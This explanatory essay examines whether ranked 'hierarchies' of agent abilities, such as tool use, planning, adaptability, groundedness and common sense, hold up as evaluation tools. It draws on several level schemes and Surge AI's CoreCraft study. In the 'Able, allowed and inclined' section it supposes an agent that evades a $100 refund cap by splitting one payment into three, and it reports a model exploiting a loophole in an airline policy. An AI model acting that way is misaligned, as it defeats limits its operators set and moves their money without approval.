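# Hierarchies of agentic capabilities as a way to evaluate autonomous AI systems

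## What a capability hierarchy claims

A capability hierarchy is a ranked set of abilities that describes how far an AI agent has developed. Abilities such as operating software correctly rank low, while planning, recovering from a failed plan, and working out what a vague request means rank higher. Developers and evaluators use these rankings to describe a system's level and explain its failures. For example, a system might plan well but get stuck when something unexpected happens. It is hard to tell whether the order is meaningful or just a convenient way to list the abilities.

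Here, an agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by acting through tools and reading the results. The field has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic requires the model itself to direct the process and the use of tools. A fixed script that calls a language model could arguably meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. The important part for ranking abilities is the cycle in the definition from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in which agents act, observe the effect, and use the feedback to adjust what they do next.

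### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a keyboard arrived broken, gives an email address, and asks for a refund. A language model handles the shop's support mail. On its own, the model can only produce text, so it cannot look up the order or issue the refund.

Engineers therefore build a harness around it, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. A harness is also commonly called a scaffold. Some writers use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for what operates during it, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the two blur in practice because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four necessary parts: the loop, an interface to tools, some way of managing the text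 the model sees at each step, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

The run starts when the harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. One tool searches orders by email address, another fetches the refund policy, and a third issues a refund when given an order number and an amount. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments. Here it requests the order search, with the customer's email address filled in. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits the request. The shop's own code runs the search, and the harness sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The result includes an order number, a price of $80 and a delivery date. The model then calls the policy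 tool, which returns a policy that covers broken goods, and calls the refund tool for $80. The loop ends when the model replies to the customer without making a tool call.

Even one of those calls can fail at any of several steps. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) lists these as recognising that a function is needed, choosing the right one, filling in its parameters from the conversation, executing it, and using the output in a reply.

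The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and everything the tools returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If a trajectory ends with the message "your refund is on its way", for example, the outcome is whether the payment database contains a refund.

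The same guide notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. This makes it harder to say that a model has "reached a level". If the harness trims old messages badly and loses the order number halfway through a task, the agent will look forgetful, and a different harness might fix this without any change to the model.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its results are usually reported as a pass rate, the share of tasks a system completes. Two agents could each complete 60 of 100 support requests but fail the rest for different reasons. Nearly all of the first agent's failures are malformed tool calls, in which it puts the customer's name where the order number belongs and the database returns an error. The second agent's calls are correctly formed, but it misunderstands what customers want,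 so it refunds some who wanted a replacement and cancels orders for others who were only asking about delivery.

Both agents score 60%. The first agent's developer should rewrite the tool descriptions or train the model on more calls, but neither change would help the second agent. The risks also differ, because the database rejects most of the first agent's mistakes, while the second agent's mistakes move real money.

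All-or-nothing grading makes this worse. Anthropic's sample grading scheme for a refund checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, sent a confirmation, showed empathy and took no more than ten turns. If an agent must pass every check, one that never verified the customer's identity gets the same zero as one that took eleven turns.

Somebody who reads the trajectories can label each failure as, for example, a bad tool call, a bad plan or a misread request. Labelling failures this way doesn't require ranking them. A capability hierarchy adds a ranking, and people who publish or use hierarchies mean at least three different things by it.

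### A list, a difficulty order or a prerequisite order

On the weakest reading, a capability hierarchy is a list of component abilities. Yehudai and colleagues treat planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory as foundational and review the tests for each, without ranking them. Numbering the abilities would not turn such a list into a ranking. If five abilities are only a list, a system's result on one implies nothing about its result on another, so all 32 combinations of passes and fails are possible. A list can still be flawed if it omits an ability or splits one in two. It can also be very useful for deciding what to fix.

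A difficulty order adds the claim that the share of systems that pass should fall from each level to the next. Individual systems can be exceptions, as long as they are a minority. A system that passes level four therefore probably passes level two, but it may not. The order also depends on the tasks and systems used to produce it. Pairing very hard tool-use tasks, with a hundred near-identical functions to choose from, with easy common-sense tasks could probably reverse the ranking.

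On the strongest reading, a hierarchy is a prerequisite order, in which no system can exercise a higher ability without the lower ones. A system that fails one level should therefore fail every level above it. Unlike a difficulty order, a prerequisite order also implies that training aimed at a high level should achieve nothing until the lower levels are in place, and that damage to a low level should disable every ability above it.

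The invented results below show the pattern that a prerequisite order implies. The column names come from a five-level hierarchy that Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at the company Surge AI proposed in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). Adaptability means noticing that an approach has failed and changing it. Groundedness means keeping to the facts of the current task without inventing or losing any.

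| System | 1. Tool use | 2. Planning | 3. Adaptability | 4. Groundedness | 5. Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

If capabilities form a hierarchy, every system passes all levels up to some point and none beyond it. This pattern is called a Guttman scale, after the social scientist Louis Guttman, who described the idea in 1944. *A Note on the Eigensystem of the Covariance Matrix* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and Suck, 2015) lists the six patterns that a perfect scale of five items permits, from all failed to all passed. The other 26 combinations of passes and failures must never occur. The number of levels a system passes therefore determines which ones it passes, so a total of three can only mean the first three levels.

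Suppose one entry changes, so that system B passes groundedness but still fails adaptability. Such a system might never invent a fact, yet repeat the same failed search until somebody stops it. B now passes three levels, as C does, but not the same three. The results therefore no longer form a scale, and if the entry is genuine, adaptability is not a prerequisite for groundedness. The order of difficulty still holds, because the number of systems passing each successive level is 4, 3, 2, 2 and 0, with one tie and no reversal.

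The claim that one level is a prerequisite for a higher one is contradicted only by results that fail the lower level and pass the higher. Passing both, failing both, and passing only the lower are all compatible with it. *Constructing Counting and Arithmetic Learning Trajectories for Kindergarteners* orders children's number skills using a method from Bart and Krus that is built on this two-by-two comparison.

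### Why the table cannot settle it

Real results are noisier than this. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, Anthropic calculates, so whether it passes depends on how many successful attempts the evaluator requires. Researchers who work with Guttman scales therefore tolerate some errors. The usual measure, the coefficient of reproducibility, is one minus the number of errors divided by the number of entries. The altered table, with one wrong entry out of twenty, scores 0.95. The conventional standard is a score of at least 0.90, plus a second index that checks whether the fit is better than chance. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills* applies this standard to tests of infants.

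The altered table therefore passes the 0.90 threshold even though it contains a counterexample. That is acceptable if the goal is a convenient scale, but it doesn't support the claim that a higher ability *cannot* occur without a lower one. The coefficient measures how rare exceptions are, and a single solid exception refutes that claim.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. A spotless table can arise with no prerequisites anywhere. The standard illustration is a formula from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which *A preference-based item response theory model to measure health* sets out. A test-taker of ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

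$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta-\theta}}$$

and, once ability is fixed, each pass or fail is independent of the others. No item needs any other item. Even so, the Guttman pattern is the likeliest one to appear.

For example, a system of ability 0, halfway between two levels with difficulties of −2 and +2, passes the easier level with probability 0.88 and the harder one with probability 0.12. If the easier level were a prerequisite for the harder one, no system could fail the easier and pass the harder. Here that combination has a probability of 0.12 times 0.12, or about 1.4%, and no other ability would make it more likely. If an evaluator tests twenty such systems, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that none will show it. The evaluator may well conclude that the harder level depends on the easier one, although the pattern comes only from a wide gap in difficulty. Davis-Stober and colleagues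 describe the limiting case, in which the formula gains a term for how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When that term grows without bound, the result is an exact Guttman scale.

Levels of similar difficulty are more informative. If two levels are unrelated and systems pass each about half the time, about a quarter of systems should pass the higher level but fail the lower one, so finding none among twenty would be surprising. An even better test is to remove a lower ability, or train it alone, and measure how the higher abilities change.

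Even a genuine dependence between capabilities may reflect only how the test was designed. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* says that a Guttman scale can arise from a rule, as when universities require a bachelor's degree for a doctorate, or from a causal chain, as when HIV infection precedes AIDS. The design of an agent test can easily act as such a rule. If a test of planning requires five correct tool calls in a row, an agent that can't make tool calls will fail it however good its plans are. Its planning might prove excellent if a person entered the calls for it, in which case tool use was a prerequisite for passing the test but perhaps not for planning.

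Developmental psychologists had this argument decades ago about Jean Piaget's stages of childhood thinking. In *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, Brainerd (1978) used the term "measurement sequence" for cases where a later behaviour consists of an earlier one plus something more, so the order in which they appear is not an empirical finding. Brainerd also objected to using stages as explanations. Explaining a child's behaviour by the child's stage is circular if that behaviour is the only evidence for the stage. The explanation avoids circularity only if researchers can measure the supposed cause separately from the behaviour. Saying that an agent failed a planning task because it is a level-one agent has the same problem.

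### Able, allowed and inclined

A capability hierarchy describes what an agent can do, while someone else decides what it is allowed to do. The shop can give its agent the refund tool, withhold it, or cap each refund at $100 without changing the agent's capabilities. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, documents a setting that restricts a model to a chosen subset of its available tools. Macedo adds the condition that at least one control in a harness must work whether or not the model obeys. A $100 cap in the payment code meets this condition, but an instruction to the model to stay under $100 does not.

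An autonomy level, in this sense, is how much an agent is allowed to do without a person, so a shop could reasonably give a very able agent a low one. Lassiter and Bent, however, define autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance, which makes it an ability. Readers of published level schemes therefore have to check whether a scheme ranks permission or ability.

An agent's inclinations are also distinct from its abilities. Suppose the shop owes a customer $300 and refunds are capped at $100. One agent hands the case to a member of staff, while another issues three refunds of $100 each. The second agent noticed an obstacle, revised its plan and reached the goal, so it may well rank higher on ability, but the shop would be right to trust it less. Anthropic reports a milder case from a flight-booking test, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy.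 The run failed the test as written, although it gave the customer a better solution. Measuring planning or adaptability cannot establish whether an airline would want such an agent at its service desk.

A run may fail because the agent could not issue the refund, because the harness did not let it, or because it chose not to. A rule that counts only completed refunds would fail the agent that stopped at the refund cap and fetched a colleague, even though that is what the shop wanted.

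## Levels set by definition

Most published level schemes for AI were made by first deciding what each level should mean and then sorting systems accordingly. The practice is older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. The car industry has a similar scale for self-driving.

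A definition can be too vague to show which level a system belongs to, and it can put levels in an order that real systems don't follow, even though it can't be false.

### Ranking by ability

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by their progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. It rates each system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

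An Emerging system matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as Superhuman but narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 counted as general but only Emerging. It could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but the general rating depends on the minimum level a system reaches across most tasks.

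On any single task, these levels form a perfect order. A system that outperforms 90% of translators also outperforms 50% of them, so it cannot be Expert without meeting the standard for Competent. This follows from arithmetic, as in Brainerd's measurement sequences, and is not evidence that one ability depends on another. Morris and colleagues leave open the order in which systems acquire different abilities, but they think it matters, because a system that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

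Nobody is responsible for assigning these levels. Morris and colleagues placed some example systems but call the placements approximate. They decline to propose a benchmark or to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks would be Competent if the rule required 80, but only Emerging if it required 90. Denying a system a level is easier, since a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the scheme, and that benchmark choice and certification remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

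OpenAI presented a simpler scale to its staff in July 2024, with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders drew up the scale as a work in progress. They told staff that the company was on the first level and close to the second, at which a system can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.

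The reported definitions differ, and none comes with a test. Bloomberg describes the third stage as systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) describes it only as systems that can take actions, a definition that even a simple refund agent would meet. Bloomberg describes the fourth stage as AI that comes up with innovations, while Axios describes it as AI that can aid in invention.

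Unlike percentiles, these stages are different kinds of work, so their order is a prediction that could be wrong. On Axios' wording, AlphaFold arguably reaches stage four, because it aids scientific discovery, without reaching stage one, because it can't hold a conversation. OpenAI could reply that the stages apply only to general-purpose systems. Even so, it isn't clear why a system would need to be able to invent things before it could run an organisation, since plenty of human organisations never invent anything.

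Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on the scale. The question arose again in September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its Astra model. Researchers disagreed about what the term meant, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that AI became general years earlier, when it acquired language. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, thought it still lacked a creative spark. None of the scale's five stages is labelled AGI, so it can't settle this disagreement.

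*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, defines five capability levels for reviewing agents at the company. A C1 system recognises patterns when called, and a C2 system reasons well enough to advise people. A C3 system also plans and calls tools. C4 adds multi-step plans that combine several tools to reach a goal, and C5 adds the monitoring and adaptation needed to run a whole operation. From C2 upwards, a system that meets one definition will usually meet those below it.

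These rankings put similar abilities in different orders. Zheng and colleagues place reasoning below tool calls, and OpenAI places reasoners below agents. Surge AI places tool use at the bottom and common-sense reasoning at the top. The rankings conflict partly because "reasoning" can mean forecasting a market or guessing what a customer wants. Still, if there were an obvious order, they would probably agree more.

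### Lists without an order

Other researchers name the abilities and don't rank them. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around "agenticness", a term from earlier work by Bent for the degree to which a system has the characteristics commonly associated with an agent. It has five dimensions:

- environmental interaction, or understanding and affecting the surroundings
- learning and adaptation, or improving and changing behaviour
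- autonomy, or operating without outside guidance
- goal-directed behaviour, or forming, understanding and achieving objectives
- temporal coherence, or staying consistent in memory, context and intent

A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, and the definitions don't make any dimension a foundation for the others. No examiner assigns a level here either, but Lassiter and Bent collect measures that evaluators can apply to each dimension. One measure of tool use, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that uses the best tool seven times, misuses a tool twice and ignores a better one once scores 0.45. Evaluators can use this score to settle a dispute about tool use, but not one about how "agentic" the whole system is.

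Yehudai and colleagues also leave their four abilities unranked, but the four don't seem to be independent. They say good planning requires, among other things, keeping track of the current state, which sounds like memory, and detecting and recovering from errors, which sounds like self-reflection. An agent with a poor memory would therefore probably do badly on planning tests too, and a developer who treats each low score as a separate problem may fix the wrong one.

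Google DeepMind moved towards a list in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Several of the researchers had also worked on "Levels of AGI". Eight of the faculties are building blocks, such as perception, memory and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Evaluators would give a system private tests of each faculty, give people the same tests under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of people the system beats. The result is a profile of ten scores instead of a level. The profile doesn't replace the 2023 levels. Their latest version, from September 2025, renames the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

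The comparison group also differs. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most such adults can't translate Hungarian at all, so a mediocre translation system would beat nearly all of them, but it might not reach the median among working Hungarian translators. The same system could therefore count as outstanding under one framework and ordinary under the other.

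Burnell and colleagues classify tool use under generating outputs and planning under executive functions. They say that producing a good output is at least partly separable from deciding which output to produce. If so, tool use may not be a prerequisite for planning. They also expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say this link still needs empirical work.

### Ranking by the user's role

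*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by autonomy rather than capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It illustrates its five levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, whom the agent asks for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause the agent and request changes but can't take over its work. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts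 only when it needs something like a password or a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues propose using autonomy certificates to decide an agent's level. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate stating the maximum level at which the agent can operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who later gave the agent a tool for editing a database would need to renew it.

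Feng and colleagues also sketch a test they call an assisted evaluation. Evaluators choose a pass rate and first run the agent with no help. If it reaches that rate, it is level 5. Otherwise, they add approvals and rejections of the kind a level 4 user would give, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds, and they assign its level based on how much help it needed.

The test doesn't quite fit the definition. Suppose the required pass rate is 80%, and an agent passes 75% of tasks alone and 85% with approvals, which makes it level 4. If the developer swaps in a stronger model that passes 82% alone, the agent becomes level 5, even though the rules for when it should ask for help haven't changed. Raising the required rate to 90% would lower the level again without any change to the agent. The test also finds the least help an agent needs, whereas a certificate would state the most autonomy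 it can exercise. Even if an agent needs no help, its developer may still want to supervise it closely.

### How free the choice of autonomy is

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a design decision separate from ability. In their example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent can ask before every action, while a weak one can run unattended if its job is narrow enough. For example, an agent with only a calculator could process sums in the background all day. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five levels for regulated work and adds a separate scale for what an agent can reach. It also treats low autonomy as often an intentional choice in high-stakes workflows. Zheng and colleagues draw a comparison with employment, where someone may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's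 approval.

This shows that a developer can restrict a capable agent's autonomy, but not that a developer can sensibly give any agent more autonomy. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy. Morris and colleagues have a separate autonomy scale that runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. They say that capability "unlocks" these levels without determining which one people should choose, and they estimate that a fully autonomous agent is likely to succeed only with Exceptional AGI or better. Zheng and colleagues turn the same idea into a rule that limits a C3 agent to at most the third of five permission levels, however low the risk.

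The example of the calculator agent suggests that such a ceiling should depend on the task. Zheng and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. But their table gives one ceiling per capability level, regardless of the task.

Asking for help also takes ability, which is a second difficulty for the design argument. A level 3 agent has to recognise when its user knows something useful, and a level 4 agent which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, managed files and ran commands, but couldn't reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence. This kept them at level 2 on Mirsky's six-level scale, because level 3 requires an agent to notice its limits and hand over to a person.

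Developers can use a harness to make any agent wait for approval before every payment, regardless of the model's ability. But an instruction to ask "when unsure" works only if the model can tell when it should be unsure, and many of the consultations in Feng and colleagues' middle levels depend on that ability. Their claim that autonomy and ability are independent therefore seems right about restricting capable agents with fixed checkpoints, but too strong as a general claim.

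### One coding agent on each scheme

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works through a computer's command line and can do general tasks by writing and running code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) includes it among 30 widely used agents, all of which had to reach at least level 2 on the scale of user roles. The other placements below apply each scheme's definitions to Claude Code.

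| Scheme | Where Claude Code falls | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and generality (Morris and colleagues) | Competent or higher at programming; general level unsettled | Which tasks count, and how many it must pass |
| Autonomy (Morris and colleagues) | Level 2 for code on request; level 4 or 5 for running a whole project | How the programmer uses it |
| OpenAI's stages (Bloomberg) | Stage 3, agents; perhaps stage 4 | Whether it must work for several days, and what counts as an innovation |
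| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Level 2 or higher; level 4 if it stops only for approvals | When it asks, and whether the user can take over |
| Capability (Zheng and colleagues) | C4, as an advanced coding agent | The reviewers' judgement |
| Agenticness (Lassiter and Bent) | No single level | Which measures evaluators choose |
| Four abilities (Yehudai and colleagues) | No level | Results on each ability |

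Some of the disagreement between scales is about what words mean. OpenAI calls its third stage "agents", while Morris and colleagues reserve "agent" for their highest autonomy level. Their latest text lists autonomous personal assistants at that level as "not yet unlocked". "Consultant" refers to an AI that a person calls on for help in Morris and colleagues' scale, but to a person whom the AI calls on in Feng and colleagues' scale.

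Other disagreements would remain even if the schemes used the same terms. If a programmer stops approving each step and lets an agent work overnight, the agent rises on both autonomy scales but stays where it was on the ability scales. Learning matters a great deal in some schemes and hardly at all in others. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them. A coding agent like that would repeat a mistake that somebody corrected the day before. It would score poorly on part of Lassiter and Bent's second dimension, but it would not fail any reported requirement of OpenAI's third stage.

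Even a single scheme can place the same system at more than one level. Staufer and colleagues explain their level 2 requirement partly by describing a system that performs most tasks independently and relies on a person for critical decisions. That sounds more like level 3 or 4 as Feng and colleagues define them, where the agent leads the work, than level 2, where agent and user share it. Kevin Feng co-wrote both papers. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments on the agents' behavior, so their index can't show how often Claude Code asks for help in practice, or whether it asks at the right moments.

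## A hierarchy drawn from failed runs in a simulated company

Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, whose paper came out in January 2026, gave AI agents 150 workplace tasks, read the failed runs, and only then named five levels to describe what had gone wrong. If the failures do follow an order, that is evidence about actual systems, which a definition can't provide.

### Inside CoreCraft

The tasks take place in CoreCraft, a simulated online shop that sells high-performance computer parts. Surge AI builds such simulations for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It can also use the same simulation as a test. The agent plays a customer-support worker, with tools for searching, creating and updating records of customers, products, orders and support tickets. People with customer-support experience wrote the tasks. The simplest need a single lookup, such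 as counting the refunds in July 2025. In a harder one, a customer's order fails a compatibility check, and the agent has to work out which parts conflict and suggest the cheapest fix.

In a post about the first round of tests, Surge AI said it chose customer support because it expects much of AI's economic value to come from everyday tasks, and because it thinks the job tests basic abilities that an agent would need in any role. The second reason is a large assumption. Ritchie and colleagues describe their levels as abilities that models must master before real-world deployment, but their evidence comes from one job in one invented company.

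Agents could make unlimited tool calls before giving a final answer. A language model then graded each result against a detailed rubric that people had written for the task. Expert evaluators read the trajectories and sorted the failures by type.

Ritchie and colleagues tested nine models in November 2025 and added newer ones in December. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed the most tasks, 61%, and its predecessor GPT-5 passed 57%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 40%, up from 19% for the model it replaced, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro passed 27%, up from 4% for its predecessor.

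The paper's summary names GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the top three, more than ten points ahead of the rest. That doesn't fit the scores, because GPT-5 is 17 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking would make sense if it counted only the newest model from each company, since Nova 2 Pro would then come next, 13 points behind. Ritchie and colleagues don't say they meant this.

### One failed run per level

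Tool use, the lowest level, means calling tools with the right arguments and using the results. One task asked for customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tiers who had outstanding high-priority support tickets. The agent should search for customers by tier and then look for their tickets. Amazon's Nova 1 Pro skipped the customer search and entered "gold" as the customer ID in the ticket search. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found the right customers but then entered "high" as the tickets' status, even though the tool had a separate "priority" argument.

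The second level is planning and goal formation, breaking a task into parts and carrying out a plan of several steps. In one task, after a product recall, an employee wanted the names of all customers with fulfilled, paid or pending orders for a certain motherboard from August 2025. The agent had to look up the product's ID, use it to search the orders, and list the customers. Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium skipped the first step and entered the product's name as its ID. GPT-4o found the ID, but Surge AI reports that it then searched only for fulfilled orders.

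An agent can also start with a sensible plan and then fail at adaptability. A customer who usually bought Vortex Labs graphics cards asked whether either of two cards would work with the parts from her last order, and what she would pay. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max made the right series of tool calls. But their searches for the brand "Vortex Labs" found nothing, because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and they reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result, then searched by product name instead.

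In the example for the fourth level, groundedness, the instructions to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo gave the date as 15 September 2025. The task required orders from 25 to 31 August, but the model searched August 2024 and then gave the year as 2025 in its answer, so someone reading only the answer would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Common-sense reasoning, the ability to infer what isn't stated in the instructions, is at the top of the hierarchy. In one task, an employee asked which of the tickets filed under "other" belonged under "returns". One customer had asked for a refund because a child had used their card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. A refund could mean a cancellation or a return, but because this customer already had the package, they would need to return it. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but left it off the list.

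### Why the order is hard to see in the failures

Ritchie and colleagues report that weaker models failed predominantly at the first two levels, stronger models mostly at the top two, and mid-range models across the hierarchy. They leave counting the failures at each level to future work, so "predominantly" could mean 55% or 95%. They also don't report how often two evaluators chose the same level for the same run. Every failed run they describe comes from a model in the November round, so they give no example of how GPT-5.2 fails.

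The level a failure belongs to is often debatable. Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer ID in one task and a product's name as a product ID in another. Both times it skipped a lookup and put the words it had into an ID field, but the first run counts as a tool-use failure and the second as a planning failure.

Some of the common-sense failures also look like planning failures. In a task about finding customers who were probably gamers, GPT-5 went through every order from August one day at a time and guessed from product names which were related to gaming. Finding the gaming products first and then searching for orders that contained them would have been much quicker. Ritchie and colleagues classify this as a lapse of common sense, but planning is mostly choosing a sensible series of steps.

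In another task, a customer asked for the best graphics card under $900 and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name on the account. According to Surge AI, it therefore never looked up her loyalty tier, which affects the price. The misreading seems like a lapse of common sense, but an evaluator looking only at the tool calls would see a missing step, much like the order types that GPT-4o forgot. Moving a few runs like these to level two would weaken the claim that strong models have largely mastered planning.

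A more serious problem is that an early failure hides the abilities above it. Suppose two agents have the same common sense, and each misreads 35% of the tasks that it hasn't already failed through a tool-use or planning mistake. The weaker agent fails 90% of tasks through such mistakes, so its common sense matters on only 10%. Out of 100 tasks, it fails 93.5, and lack of common sense causes 3.5 of those failures, or under 4%. The stronger agent fails only 5% of tasks through early mistakes. It fails about 38 out of 100 in total, and lack of common sense causes about 33 of those failures, or 87%.

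An evaluator would find the weak agent stuck at the bottom of the hierarchy and the strong one stuck at the top, even though they differ only in tool use and planning. The invented agents pass 6.5% and 62% of tasks, close to the real scores of Nova 1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that weak models rarely got to tasks where common sense was the main obstacle, because they failed earlier, so the failures can't show whether those models lacked common sense. A better test would give every model the text of the refund ticket and ask whether it describes a return, which requires no tools.

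One of the paper's examples seems to contradict the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max accepted an empty search result and reported that the shop didn't carry the Vortex Labs cards. They failed to adapt, but they didn't invent anything, so in that run they arguably met level four without level three, which a prerequisite order rules out. One run isn't enough to show that either model was well grounded in general, though counts for each level might be.

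Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite profile. While looking up a customer, it searched for an email address that it had made up, and when the search failed, it recovered by trying other details. A strict ladder allows an agent to be adaptable but poorly grounded, but it gives no reason to expect that adaptability, the lower ability, could make up for poor grounding. The recovery depended on luck, because the search for the made-up address happened to fail. In another run, Sonnet 4.5 listed normal-priority tickets as high priority. Nothing failed this time, and the mistake went into the final answer.

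### What Surge AI claims for the hierarchy

Ritchie and colleagues say that the abilities can overlap, reinforce each other and develop in parallel, and that the hierarchy is best understood as a diagnostic aid rather than a strict sequence. In its post, Surge AI calls the hierarchy "only a first approximation". But it also claims that a model can begin to show something like common sense only once it is highly proficient at the lower levels, which very nearly makes those levels prerequisites.

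The modest version is easier to defend, but it also needs evidence. A diagnosis is useful if different evaluators would usually agree on it and if addressing the weakness it names helps. The paper has no data on whether evaluators agree. Ritchie and colleagues take the improvement from Nova 1 Pro to Nova 2 Pro as a sign that targeted training can fix low-level gaps, but a higher pass rate doesn't show how Amazon trained the model or which kind of failure became rarer.

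Surge AI also sells training data and reinforcement-learning environments, so it benefits if developers conclude that their models have specific gaps that training can fill. This doesn't make the failed runs less real, but it would be good to have someone with no commercial interest in the result label a sample of them independently.

### Strong models with low-level failures

In February 2026 Surge AI launched CoreCraft as a public benchmark with a changed set of tasks. An agent now had to meet every criterion in the rubric to pass a task. It has 23 tools and can take up to 1,000 steps to search a company with more than 2,500 records. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 passed around 30% of tasks at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Only GPT-5.2 at maximum effort passed more than 40%.

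Surge AI described four kinds of failure, two of which involve searching. In the first, GPT-5.2 had to find the most popular motherboard over the previous two months. The order search returns at most ten results, and the searches for all four motherboards hit that limit. GPT-5.2 decided that it couldn't count the orders and suggested asking a colleague for a report. Opus 4.6 searched again for orders placed before the earliest one it had found, and repeated this until there were no more.

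Opus 4.6 got stuck on a different search. CoreCraft's knowledge base search returns only articles that contain the exact text of the query, as the tool's description explains, so short queries work best. Opus was trying to help a customer whose computer fans wouldn't turn on. It tried six queries, including "cooling fan not starting", and none returned anything. A search for "fan" would have found the relevant guide. GPT-5.2 made the same mistake nine times in a row on a question about a monitor, without trying the word "monitor" by itself.

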